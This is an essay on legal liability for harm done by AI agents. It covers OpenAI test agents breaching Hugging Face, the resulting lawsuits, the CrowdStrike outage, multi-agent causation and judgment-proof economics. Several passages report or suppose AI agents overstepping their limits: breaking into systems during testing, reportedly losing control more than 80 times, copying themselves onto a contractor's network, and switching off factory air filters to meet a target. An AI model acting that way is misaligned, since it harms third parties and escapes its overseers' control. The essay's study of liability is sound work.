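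*Amazon v. Perplexity* is the closest decision so far. Amazon accused the AI company Perplexity of covertly using agents to enter private Amazon customer accounts. On 5 August 2026 a US appeals court ruled that Amazon was unlikely to succeed under the federal act, but it did not finally decide the claim. Perplexity's agents were also acting for human users, so the ruling does not settle what happens when an agent goes somewhere nobody sent it.

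Gabriel Weil told Bloomberg that current law may hold nobody liable when an agent does something for which a human could be prosecuted, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). Negligence law makes this less likely, since a careless developer can owe damages for an intrusion it never intended. But a victim with purely financial losses may lose a negligence claim because nobody was physically hurt, and a claim under the hacking statute because nobody meant to break in. The victim has an even weaker case if the developer was careful. Bills in Congress from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy and from Representative Lori Trahan would make developers liable for some of this harm.

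### The Hugging Face breach as a legal case

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models, one of them unreleased. About 700 agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They accessed five customer datasets but did not affect other models, apps or software packages, according to the Vietnamese newspaper Sài Gòn Giải Phóng's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, which cites NBC News. Hugging Face had to review more than 17,000 actions by the agents, contain the breach and report it to the authorities.

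Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, then asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power, which the Hugging Face community would use to build cyber defences, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* and Ticong's (2026) *Hugging Face CEO Asks OpenAI for Agent Traces, $100M Compute*. Headlines described this as a bill for $100 million. He also asked OpenAI to publish the records of what the agents had done. OpenAI had publicly committed to neither when The Next Web wrote about the request in July. Delangue has since said he has no plans to sue, and a developer owes no damages to a victim who never brings a claim.

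Hugging Face would have had good evidence of breach. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) describes a complaint alleging that OpenAI ran the tests without the filters meant to stop high-risk hacking. OpenAI would also have struggled to argue that a break-in was unforeseeable, because it was testing how well its agents could break into systems. In CBS News' *Hugging Face CEO Clément Delangue on "Face the Nation with Margaret Brennan"* (2026), Delangue attributed the incident to engineers' mistakes and compared the agents to a dishwasher that someone has filled with the wrong product.

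In a negligence suit, Hugging Face would need to prove that an engineer made a mistake in setting up the test, and in California OpenAI could not use the machine's independence as a defence. The Next Web suggests roughly the opposite, that OpenAI would owe an apology rather than a fund if an engineer set up the test badly, and that it would cost OpenAI more if the machine escaped by itself.

The weak point would have been the kind of harm, since Hugging Face's known losses are mostly the cost of dealing with the breach. Products liability would probably not have helped, because OpenAI was running an internal test. That leaves the hacking laws, and California's version lets a computer's owner recover the cost of checking it for damage if the intruder accessed it knowingly and without permission. Fortune (2026) reported from the Black Hat security conference that OpenAI's staff have repeatedly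 said the AI acted in a way the company "did not intend". That helps OpenAI under a law that requires knowledge, but it may not be enough to defeat the claim.

### The lawsuits that followed

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September 2026. According to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026), the complaint alleges that the agents "knowingly" entered Hugging Face's systems and that employees or officers caused this "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". To accept the first allegation, a court would have to decide that a program can know something. The second depends on evidence of what people knew and looks more promising. The complaint lists a May attack by OpenAI's agents on RubyGems, a software library service. That attack became public only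 after July, but it would matter a good deal if OpenAI's staff already knew about it.

LASST wants only an injunction. It does not own the hacked computers, so it cannot claim compensation under California's hacking law. It relies instead on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a private plaintiff sue over violations of other laws but does not provide damages. The plaintiff must have lost its own money or property. LASST claims that it had to divert resources to educating regulators and the public about the hack, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. The state's supreme court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023). OpenAI may reply that explaining AI incidents is part of LASST's purpose.

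OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit", and no ruling had been reported by December 2026. If LASST wins, Hugging Face will receive nothing. An order telling OpenAI not to knowingly access computers without permission would mostly repeat existing law, though a court could punish OpenAI for contempt if it disobeyed. An order to change how OpenAI develops and tests models would be a greater burden on the company.

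California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has also sued OpenAI in San Francisco. According to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı*, he claims that OpenAI's testing endangered the public, apparently a public nuisance claim, and that the company broke the Unfair Competition Law. Sài Gòn Giải Phóng reports that, according to his complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, although it had publicly disclosed 27 incidents. That figure could help later victims prove foreseeability. Unlike LASST, the attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Even if a court counted all 17,000 actions as separate violations, which is far from certain, the penalties would total at most $42.5 million, and the money would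 go to public funds.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026, before the breach, over the alleged dangers of ChatGPT. The complaint combines consumer-protection and common-law claims and seeks to hold Altman personally liable. A federal judge sent the case back to state court in September (Dickerson, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, 2026). On 28 September, Uthmeier cited the Hugging Face breach in asking the court to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards and approval (WLRN, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI responded that it had already paused training of its most capable models. A judge in Highlands County will decide the request (FOX 13, *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI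 model development*), and no ruling had come to light by December. A long halt could cost OpenAI far more than Hugging Face could have claimed.

### European law

The stroke patient would have an easier case in the European Union. The revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market from 9 December 2026, counts software, including AI systems, as a product, except for free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. She would have to prove that the agent was defective and that the defect caused her injury, but not that anyone was careless. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. They must also presume a defect if she shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use, unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. This resembles the malfunction doctrine that Ramakrishnan wants for American negligence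 law. Manufacturers can still escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defence could matter a great deal for frontier models, although member states may restrict it.

The hospitals and banks could not claim under the directive, because only natural persons can. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property that the owner does not use exclusively for professional purposes, and loss of data that the owner does not use professionally. A depositor who misses a rent payment because the bank's systems are down has suffered none of these. An internal test like OpenAI's would probably fall outside the directive too, because a manufacturer is not liable for a product it never put on the market or into service.

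Businesses harmed by an agent have to rely on the fault-based law of each member state. In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some circumstances, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what its system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally did so that October. A European hospital suing the developer would therefore have to prove fault and causation under national law, which would also determine its access to the developer's records.

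## Losses that are widely spread, purely financial or hard to trace

The stroke patient has a claim large enough to interest a lawyer, but a depositor whose rent payment fails during the shutdown may owe her landlord only a $40 late fee. Her bank loses far more, but its loss is purely financial. If several companies' agents were working on the servers that night, perhaps nobody can tell which one caused the shutdown. In all these situations, a careless developer can end up paying nothing even if it has the money.

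### Small losses to many people

If 10 million depositors lose $40 each, the total is $400 million. Nobody sues, because filing a case in a US federal court costs about $400, ten times what each depositor lost, and even a small-claims court would cost most of them a morning's wages.

A class action lets a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. The lawyers usually take a share of the winnings, often a quarter to a third, so a successful $400 million claim could earn them $100 million or more. When class members have to file a claim to be paid, most don't. The US Federal Trade Commission found in 2019 that the median claim rate in such settlements was 9% among those it studied. Low claim rates leave victims poorly compensated, but they need not weaken the developer's incentive to be careful, as long as the settlement fixes the total payout and unclaimed money doesn't go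 back to the developer.

A court will allow a class action for damages only if the questions that class members share outweigh those that differ from person to person. All 10 million depositors share the question of whether the developer was careless. Their late fees are easy to add up from bank records, but one depositor may also have lost an apartment, while another lost a week's sleep. State laws also differ. In April 2026 a federal appeals court agreed to review a class action in which the trial judge planned to apply 27 different state damages regimes, according to *In re Juul* (2026) by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that had urged the court to review the case. An agent that harmed people across the country would raise the same difficulty.

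Arbitration clauses are another obstacle. Many companies' terms require customers to take disputes to a private arbitrator individually. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), AT&T had charged a couple about $30 in sales tax on a phone it advertised as free. The US Supreme Court enforced a clause that ruled out class actions, although California's courts treated such clauses as unconscionable. These clauses should not bind outsiders, but many depositors use ChatGPT, and OpenAI's 2024 consumer terms required most US users to arbitrate and to give up class actions. OpenAI could try to enforce the clause against those depositors, as Meta could try to enforce its liability cap.

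To have standing in federal court, plaintiffs must also show a concrete injury. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for a government list of terrorists and other criminals. It had sent the flag to outside businesses for only 1,853 of them, and the Supreme Court held that the rest could not recover damages for the false flag. In April 2026, an appeals court similarly ruled against Southwest Airlines customers who had sued over the airline's safety assurances after two crashes grounded the Boeing 737 MAX 8. The court found no plausible injury, according to *5th Circuit* (2026), from the legal news service Mealey's. People whom an AI agent endangered but did not hurt would probably lack standing for the same reason.

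State attorneys general can avoid most of these problems. They sue in the public's name, so they don't need a court to approve a class, and they haven't signed arbitration clauses. Many consumer laws let them seek refunds for residents as well as penalties. In 1998, 46 states settled with the largest tobacco companies for about $206 billion over 25 years. But attorneys general choose their cases, and most have small staffs. A $400 million loss averages about $8 million per state, which may not seem worth several years of litigation against a frontier developer.

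### Purely financial losses

The banks can afford lawyers, but they have suffered pure economic loss, meaning financial loss without damage to their own property or bodily injury to anyone. US courts usually refuse to compensate such losses in negligence cases.

The leading case is *Robins Dry Dock & Repair Co. v. Flint* (1927). Flint and his partners had chartered a steamship and lost the use of it for about two weeks after a dry dock carelessly damaged its propeller during maintenance. The Supreme Court held that they could not recover their lost profits from the dry dock, which had damaged somebody else's ship and did not know about their contract. *Robins* was a maritime case, but most state courts apply a similar rule on land. In the data-centre accident, the data centre is in the shipowner's position, and the banks resemble the charterers because they used the servers without owning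 them.

Judges adopted the rule because they feared endless claims. Benjamin Cardozo, then New York's chief judge, warned in *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931) of liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class." A federal appeals court faced this problem in *Louisiana ex rel. Guste v. M/V Testbank* (1985), after two ships collided near New Orleans and spilled a toxic chemical, and the authorities closed the waterway. Marinas, seafood wholesalers, restaurants and tackle shops sued. The court rejected their claims because it saw no principled way to limit who could recover. The data-centre shutdown would raise the same problem, because shops would lose sales when customers could not pay, and the shops' suppliers would lose orders.

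Economists have a better argument for the rule, which is that some financial losses are transfers. If one bank's systems go down and its customers open accounts elsewhere, that bank loses money but its rivals gain it. A developer that had to repay every lost sale would pay for more than the harm it did to society and might spend too much on prevention. But this argument covers only part of the loss, because nobody benefits when staff sit idle, payments never happen or customers waste days on the phone.

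The rule has exceptions, and a bank would certainly try them:

- A claimant whose own property was damaged can usually recover the lost profits that followed. If the agent had wiped computers that belonged to the bank, the bank would have a better case, although courts disagree about whether data counts as property.
- Some states allow claims by people whose losses the defendant had particular reason to foresee. In *J'Aire Corp. v. Gregory* (1979), California's supreme court let an airport restaurant sue a contractor whose slow renovation had kept it closed. New Jersey's let an airline sue in *People Express Airlines v. Consolidated Rail* (1985), after a chemical leak emptied its terminal.
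- Legislatures can create a right to sue. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which lets businesses claim profits lost because of damage to natural resources they do not own.

California's courts have since read their exception narrowly. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), thousands of people left their homes near a leaking gas storage facility, and local businesses lost their customers for months. The state's supreme court rejected the businesses' claims. The restaurant in *J'Aire* was one known tenant whom the renovation was meant to benefit, while the gas leak affected a whole neighbourhood. The banks seem closer to the businesses near the leak, unless the developer knew which firms depended on those servers.

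Public nuisance might offer a way round the rule. It covers unreasonable interference with a right that everyone shares, such as using a road or clean water. Private claimants must show a different kind of injury from everyone else's, which is hard when losses are widespread. In *532 Madison Avenue Gourmet Foods v. Finlandia Center* (2001), part of an office tower collapsed and the city closed the surrounding blocks. New York's highest court dismissed the shopkeepers' nuisance claims because the whole area had suffered in the same way. A state does not have to show a different kind of injury, which is one reason California's nuisance claim against OpenAI deserves attention. But Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million nuisance judgment against an opioid maker in 2021, and judges may be just as reluctant to treat reliable computers as a public right.

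### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

The closest real accident to the data-centre example is the CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024, which did not involve an AI agent. The security company sent out a faulty update to Falcon, its program for protecting computers against hackers. More than 8.5 million Windows computers crashed, costing the affected companies an estimated $5.4 billion, according to ITPro's *Shareholder lawsuit over 2024 CrowdStrike outage dismissed*. The outage disrupted airlines, banks, hospitals and 911 emergency lines, among others, according to Newsmax's *CrowdStrike Defeats Lawsuit Over Major Outage* (2026).

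The $5.4 billion figure matches an estimate by the insurance firm Parametrix. That estimate counted only the direct losses of Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft, so the worldwide total must have been higher. Parametrix expected insurance to cover 10% to 20% of the Fortune 500 losses, or roughly $0.5 billion to $1.1 billion. The analytics firm CyberCube put insured losses worldwide at $400 million to $1.5 billion.

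Those insurance payments came mostly from the victims' own policies. Seven of United Airlines' insurers paid its claim, and United sued the eighth, Homesite, over a $5 million share, according to Insurance Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026). Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says* reports that Homesite replied that third parties had already compensated United in full. An insurer that pays such a claim can often sue whoever caused the loss, but it takes over the customer's rights, so it also faces the liability cap in the customer's contract.

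Delta Air Lines says a faulty CrowdStrike update led it to cancel more than 7,000 flights and lose about $500 million. In August 2024, CrowdStrike's lawyers said its contract with Delta capped its liability in the single-digit millions, less than 2% of that loss. Delta sued in Georgia that October. *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note in CrowdStrike's financial filings, lists computer trespass among Delta's claims. Delta also alleges gross negligence, which could defeat the cap. In May 2025 a state judge let most of the case go ahead, noting Delta's allegation that CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had tested the update on a single computer. The case was still open in January 2026. Even if Delta recovered its full losses, that sum would somewhat overstate the overall harm, because many of the customers it lost presumably flew with its competitors.

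The passengers had no contract with CrowdStrike, so no cap applied to them, but they fared worse. On the first day, airlines delayed up to 46,000 flights and cancelled more than 5,100, according to the complaint quoted in Bloomberg Tax's *CrowdStrike Defeats Air Traveler Class Action Over Mass Outage*. Eight passengers brought a class action for negligence and public nuisance, seeking compensation for hotels, new flights, medication, a house-sitter and, in one case, wear on a car.

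In June 2025, Judge Robert Pitman of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas dismissed the passengers' suit, *Del Rio v. CrowdStrike*, without considering whether CrowdStrike had been careless. He relied on the Airline Deregulation Act, which stops states from enforcing laws related to an airline's prices, routes or services. He reasoned that the passengers could not have used state tort law against the airlines for these delays, so they could not use it against CrowdStrike, whose software was central to the same services. He added that software suppliers facing such claims would probably charge airlines more. Economists would see that price increase as the purpose of liability, but the statute Pitman was applying protects airlines from state regulation and did not allow him to weigh the economics.

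In *Del Rio v. CrowdStrike* (2026), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit affirmed Pitman's decision in May with a single word. *Flyer Says Justices Must Hear CrowdStrike Tech-Outage Suit* (Curley, 2026) reports that a passenger asked the Supreme Court in September to take the case, arguing that appeals courts increasingly disagree about the Act. A suit by a state attorney general might also have failed, because *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992), the main precedent in Pitman's ruling, stopped state attorneys general from policing airline fare advertisements.

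Computer Weekly's *Texas judge throws out second lawsuit over CrowdStrike outage* concludes that Pitman's decision effectively shields CrowdStrike from consumer suits over disruption to its customers. That overstates the decision's reach, because the Act concerns airlines and would not stop a hospital patient from suing. Even if the Supreme Court revives the case, most of the passengers will still have to overcome the rule on pure economic loss, and then persuade a judge that claims as different as one over a house-sitter in Iowa and one over a worn-out car belong in the same class action.

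CrowdStrike's share price fell 32% in 11 days, wiping out $25 billion of market value. In January 2026 Pitman dismissed the shareholders' suit too, though he allowed them to file an amended complaint. A fall that large must have frightened CrowdStrike's managers, but the shares had recovered by early 2025, and the shareholders' losses did not compensate passengers who had missed flights.

A faulty update resembles an agent's error in the ways that determine who is harmed. One supplier's product had deep access to millions of machines, the failure spread before anyone could react, and many of the victims had never heard of the supplier. Such accidents recur. Computer Weekly describes a Cloudflare outage in November 2025 that began when a small configuration change produced an unexpectedly large file that spread across the company's network.

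The CrowdStrike outage is less like an AI agent's error when it comes to proving the cause. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes and later traced the crash to software that expected 21 inputs but received 20. The same file crashed one Windows machine after another, and nobody disputed that it was CrowdStrike's. An agent may work well in a thousand offices and badly in one, which could keep some accidents smaller than CrowdStrike's but also makes them harder to trace.

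### When nobody can say which agent did it

Suppose three agents from three developers had access to the data centre's servers. A security agent wrongly told the maintenance agent that the safety check was broken, the maintenance agent switched the check off, and a cost-cutting agent had already shut down the backup machines. If the hospitals can show that all three developers were careless and that each agent's error was necessary for the accident, joint and several liability works well because it leaves the developers to settle how to divide the damages among themselves. But many states have restricted the rule. California keeps it for economic losses such as medical bills but makes each defendant pay only its own share of damages for pain and suffering.

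The hospitals have a much harder case if only one agent caused the shutdown and the logs are missing. Suppose they lost $200 million, and experts put the chances that the three developers' agents were responsible at 40%, 40% and 20%. No developer's agent is more likely than not to be responsible, so under the ordinary rule none of them has to pay. Courts have developed several ways around this rule, with very different results. The table assumes that the three developers have 70%, 25% and 5% of the market.

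| | Developer A pays | Developer B pays | Developer C pays | Victims receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rule | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Each must prove its innocence, and none can | up to $200 million | up to $200 million | up to $200 million | $200 million |
| Market-share liability | $140 million | $50 million | $10 million | $200 million |
| Proportional liability | $80 million | $80 million | $40 million | $200 million |

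*Summers v. Tice* (1948) is the source for making defendants prove that they did not cause the harm. Two hunters carelessly fired towards a third, and a pellet hit him in the eye. He could not tell who had fired it, so California's supreme court held both liable unless one could show that the pellet wasn't his. That was fair because both had been careless. If two of the three AI developers had taken every reasonable precaution, a court should not make them pay for the third's carelessness.

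Market-share liability comes from *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell developed cancer, which she blamed on DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy. About 200 companies had made DES to the same formula, and decades later she could not find out which one had made her mother's pills. California's supreme court let her sue the makers of a substantial share of the drug. Each would pay in proportion to its sales unless it proved it could not have supplied her mother. Since the pills were identical, a company with 20% of the market had probably caused about 20% of the injuries.

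AI agents are not interchangeable in this way. In the table, developer A pays 70% of the damages although there is only a 40% chance that its agent caused the loss. A developer that sold many careful agents would pay for its competitors' careless ones, and would have less reason to stay careful. The method might work where several companies run identical copies of one freely downloadable model for customers. But the model's developer would then be known, and the only uncertainty would be which company ran the copy that caused the loss.

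Proportional liability suits agents better. Each developer pays for the share of the harm it probably caused, so one that makes its agent safer can expect to pay less. Under this approach, a developer that carelessly left out the precaution discussed earlier, which removes only 40% of the risk, would pay 40% of the loss instead of nothing. US courts have mostly confined the approach to medical malpractice. In *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), a doctor's failure to diagnose stomach cancer deprived a patient of a 37.5% chance of survival, and Massachusetts' highest court approved damages of 37.5% of the value of his life.

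Proportional liability is also the natural answer when an agent raises a risk across a whole population. Suppose an agent that runs a factory switches off the air filters for a month to meet a production target. Doctors would have expected 100 cancers in the town over the following years, and they find 120. With $b$ expected cases and $r$ extra ones, the chance that the agent caused any particular case is

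$$\frac{r}{b + r}$$

The chance that the agent caused any one patient's cancer is 20 out of 120, or one in six. The ordinary rule requires a chance above one half, so all 120 patients would lose, although the agent gave 20 of them cancer. On these figures alone, patients could win only if the agent more than doubled the cancer rate. All of them could then win, and the firm would pay even for the 100 cancers that would have happened anyway. Under proportional liability, if each cancer does $1 million of harm, each of the 120 patients receives a sixth of that, and the firm pays $20 million, the harm its agent did.

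One objection is that 100 of those patients receive money for harm the agent did not cause, while the other 20 get far too little. This is a serious objection if tort law is meant to do justice between two people, but less so if it is meant to make firms careful. Another difficulty is estimating the probabilities. Epidemiologists can often estimate a cancer rate, but a server shutdown may happen only once. Since a single rerun would prove little, experts could run copies of the three agents a thousand times in a simulated data centre to estimate how often each one goes wrong in those conditions.

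Good records would make many of these estimates unnecessary. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a man who lets an agent speed up his home internet. The agent copies itself, brings in agents built on other companies' models, and uses a defence contractor's network without permission. When the FBI arrives three months later, some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody will admit to running the one that approved the connection. Arbel and colleagues want the law to tie every action an agent takes to an identifiable human, much as banks must know who their customers are. They also want to give groups of agents a separate legal identity.

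Companies have mixed reasons to keep such records voluntarily, because a log may clear a developer or be the best evidence against it. Ramakrishnan expects the threat of liability to discourage frontier developers from investigating and disclosing risks, and it could discourage them from keeping logs too. US courts can punish a company for destroying evidence once it expects a lawsuit, but that does not oblige anyone to create the evidence. The EU's AI Act requires systems it classifies as high-risk to record events automatically. Businesses that use these systems must generally keep the logs for at least six months, though the stroke patient might take longer than that to find a lawyer.

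A legislature could require longer storage of logs and let courts presume that a missing log would have counted against whoever should have kept it. Developers would then have a reason to keep even records that might embarrass them. Identifiers are harder to enforce, because someone who runs a downloaded model on a private computer can remove them. If that person's agent causes the accident, the other developers' logs may show that their own agents weren't responsible, and the hospitals may still have nobody to sue.

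## When the harm exceeds what the firm can pay

Suppose the earlier obstacles are gone. Victims can prove from the logs that the developer's agent caused the data-centre shutdown, courts compensate purely financial losses, and everyone harmed sues and wins. If the harm comes to $100 billion and the developer has $20 billion, the victims still go without $80 billion. The developer could have foreseen this when deciding how much to spend on safety. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, the economist Steven Shavell (1986) analysed how a limit on what a firm can pay changes such decisions. In his simplest example, someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm has no more reason to avoid the accident than if it would do only $30,000 of harm.

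### Shavell's model

A firm spends $x$ a year on care. An accident then has probability $p(x)$ and does harm $h$, and the firm owns assets worth $A$. More care makes an accident less likely, though each extra dollar helps less than the one before. Society bears the cost of both care and accidents, so the best level of care is the one that minimizes the total:

$$x + p(x)h$$

At that level, the last dollar of care prevents one dollar of expected harm. In symbols, $-p'(x)h = 1$, where $-p'(x)$ is how much one more dollar lowers the probability of harm.

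Under strict liability, a firm that can pay for all the harm faces the same total as society and chooses the same level of care. A firm that may not be able to pay minimizes a different total:

$$x + p(x)\min(h, A)$$

When $A$ is less than $h$, the firm stops spending on care once $-p'(x)A = 1$. At that point, another dollar of care would save the firm only a dollar in expected liability, but it would prevent $h/A$ dollars of expected harm. For a developer with $20 billion in assets facing a $100 billion accident, that ratio is five. The developer will fund a precaution that prevents $6 of expected harm per dollar and reject one that prevents $4, although both prevent more harm than they cost. Poorer firms reject more precautions, and Shavell shows that a firm with few enough assets takes no care.

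The limit also makes firms too willing to start risky activities. Shavell imagines an electric utility that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses, because the utility has only $100 million to lose. An AI developer can face a similar choice. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance each year of causing a $100 billion accident, earns its developer $400 million a year before damages, and benefits nobody else. Its expected harm is $1 billion a year, so society would be better off without it. But a developer with $20 billion in assets expects to pay only $200 million a year in damages, so it sells the agent and expects to profit by $200 million a year.

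### One precaution under two rules

Suppose the testing programme costs $150 million a year and cuts the yearly risk of a $100 billion accident from 1% to 0.5%. It prevents $500 million of expected harm a year. Under strict liability, a developer that can pay at most $20 billion sees its expected liability fall from $200 million a year to $100 million. It would spend $150 million to save $100 million, so it doesn't run the programme.

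A negligence rule can lead to a better decision. The programme easily passes Learned Hand's test, since it costs less than a third of the harm it prevents, and a court might well treat it as part of reasonable care. If it does, a developer that runs the programme owes nothing even if the accident happens. Spending $150 million then saves the developer the whole $200 million of expected damages, instead of the half it would save under strict liability, so it runs the programme. Shavell explains that proper care removes liability altogether under negligence, while under strict liability it only makes a payment less likely.

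The table adds the cost of the programme to the damages that the developer expects to pay each year.

| Developer's assets | No programme, either rule | Programme, strict liability | Programme, negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $100 million | $200 million | $150 million |
| $20 billion | $200 million | $250 million | $150 million |
| $40 billion | $400 million | $350 million | $150 million |
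| $100 billion | $1 billion | $650 million | $150 million |

Under strict liability, the programme pays for itself only if the developer has at least $30 billion to lose, because cutting the risk of ruin by half a percentage point is then worth at least $150 million. Under negligence, the threshold is $15 billion, where a 1% risk of ruin has an expected cost of $150 million.

But negligence does not keep the $400 million agent off the market. Even with the testing programme, the agent costs society $650 million a year ($150 million in testing and $500 million in expected harm). Under negligence, a developer that runs the programme owes no damages, so it makes $250 million a year from the agent, however rich it is. Under strict liability, a developer with more than $50 billion would lose money on the agent and withdraw it. Shavell acknowledges that negligence encourages too much risky activity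 even among firms that could pay for all the harm.

### What the court has to know

The $15 billion threshold applies only if a court can tell whether the developer ran the programme and knows that reasonable care required it. A testing programme leaves records, but other kinds of care, such as an engineer's decision to spend another week investigating a strange result, leave almost none. If no court would notice that this care was missing, a developer can skip it under negligence without being held liable, whatever its assets. Strict liability gives a rich developer a reason to take even hidden precautions, because preventing accidents reduces the damages it pays.

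A court may also know about a precaution but be unsure whether the developer should have taken it. AI safety methods change quickly, and experts could disagree about whether the programme looked worthwhile when the developer turned it down. The developer with $20 billion will run the programme only if it thinks a court is at least 75% likely to blame it for not doing so, since 75% of $200 million is $150 million. A developer that puts the chance at 50% would need $30 billion before it would run the programme, the same as under strict liability.

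A causation requirement weakens the case for negligence further. In the example, a careless developer pays for every accident, although half would have happened even with the programme. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan (2005), in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, assume instead that a careless firm pays only for the accidents its carelessness caused. Skipping the programme then adds half a percentage point to the chance of having to pay, as it does under strict liability, and the threshold goes back up to $30 billion. In a paper with Gerrit de Geest two years earlier, Dari-Mattiacci had expected negligence to keep its advantage under this assumption.

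Even the $30 billion threshold holds only if someone can tell which accidents the programme would have prevented. If no one can, the victims fall just short of proving causation, because the programme removes only half of the risk. A developer that skipped it might then owe nothing.

### Precautions that limit the damage

Care in Shavell's model makes an accident less likely but no less severe. Limiting how many machines the agent can update at once instead reduces the harm each error does, without reducing the number of errors. *Judgment Proofness Under Four Different Precaution Technologies* (Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest, 2003) shows that under strict liability, a firm takes either the ideal amount of care that only reduces severity or none.

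Suppose the limit also costs $150 million a year, because updates take longer, and halves the harm to $50 billion. Like the testing programme, it prevents $500 million of expected harm a year. A developer with $20 billion would still save nothing by adopting it. A developer with $60 billion could pay for the smaller accident in full, but it would also decline the limit, because $150 million in costs plus $500 million in expected damages is more than the $600 million in expected damages it would face otherwise. The limit becomes worth adopting for a developer with $65 billion, more than twice the threshold for the testing programme.

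A firm that rejects the limit may then spend too much on preventing accidents. The developer with $60 billion would pay up to $300 million a year to halve the risk of losing all of it. If it had adopted the limit, it would have only $50 billion to lose, and halving the risk would be worth $250 million a year to it. Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest give the example of a shipowner who can buy navigation equipment, which prevents wrecks, or lifeboats, which save people after one. A developer that rejects the limit would spend too much on its equivalent of navigation equipment.

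Negligence works much better for precautions of this kind. If courts require the limit, a developer that leaves it out faces a 1% chance of losing everything, so the limit is worth at least $150 million to any developer with $15 billion or more. Causation also matters less, because a careless developer with $20 billion would lose everything even if it owed only the extra $50 billion of harm that the limit would have prevented. A court can also check for a limit on the number of machines more easily than it can judge a training method, because the limit is either in the software or not.

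### Care paid for out of the same assets

Shavell treats care as something like a driver's attention, which leaves the driver's bank balance alone. He did this mostly to keep the mathematics simple. A developer pays for testing in cash, which its victims can no longer collect. Beard (1990), in *Bankruptcy and Care Choice*, showed that such a firm may take too little care or too much. Under strict liability, a firm that cannot pay for the whole accident minimizes

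$$x + p(x)(A - x)$$

Miceli and Segerson (2002), in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*, explain why a firm that can almost pay for the full harm may spend more on care than society would want. If an accident bankrupts the firm, each dollar it spent on care leaves a dollar less for the victims, and the firm is no worse off. The firm bears the cost of care only if there is no accident, so a dollar of care costs it $1 - p(x)$ dollars on average, where $p(x)$ is the probability of an accident when the firm spends $x$ on care.

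For rare catastrophes, this discount is tiny. At a risk of 0.5%, it is half a cent on the dollar and lowers the strict-liability threshold for the testing programme from $30 billion to $29.85 billion. The discount would matter more to a small firm with a 30% chance of a ruinous accident.

A later article, *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, finds that when care costs money, strict liability can produce more care than negligence, which reverses Shavell's ranking. The reversal occurs in the example if a careless developer pays only for the accidents its carelessness caused. The developer then needs $30 billion in assets to have a financial incentive to take care under negligence and $29.85 billion under strict liability, so the choice of rule hardly matters.

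### Firms already fear ruin

Developers can reply that no company wants to go bankrupt, whether it would owe $20 billion or $100 billion. That fear is real and may be stronger than Shavell's model implies. In a bankruptcy, shareholders lose the profits they expected in later years as well as the assets that victims can collect. Some of that value disappears when staff leave and customers go elsewhere. If bankruptcy would cost the $20 billion developer's shareholders $40 billion, halving a 1% annual risk would be worth $200 million a year to them, so they would want the testing programme even under strict liability.

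Shareholders can lose only what the company is worth to them, so their fear of an accident stops growing once the harm is large enough to ruin the company. *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* (Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest, 2004) gives the example of a firm with assets of 100 and a 10% chance of an accident. If carelessness raises the harm from 120 to 240, expected harm doubles from 12 to 24, but the firm's expected payment stays at 10. If carelessness instead doubles the chance of the accident, the firm's expected payment doubles too. Fear of ruin therefore gives firms some reason to prevent disasters, but no reason to make them smaller unless the harm would become small enough for the firm to survive.

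Fear of liability can even push a developer towards the design that risks the worst disaster. Suppose a developer with $20 billion is choosing between three agent designs with the same expected harm.

| Yearly chance of an accident | Harm | Expected harm per year | Developer's expected payment per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $20 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 1% | $100 billion | $1 billion | $200 million |
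| 0.1% | $1 trillion | $1 billion | $20 million |

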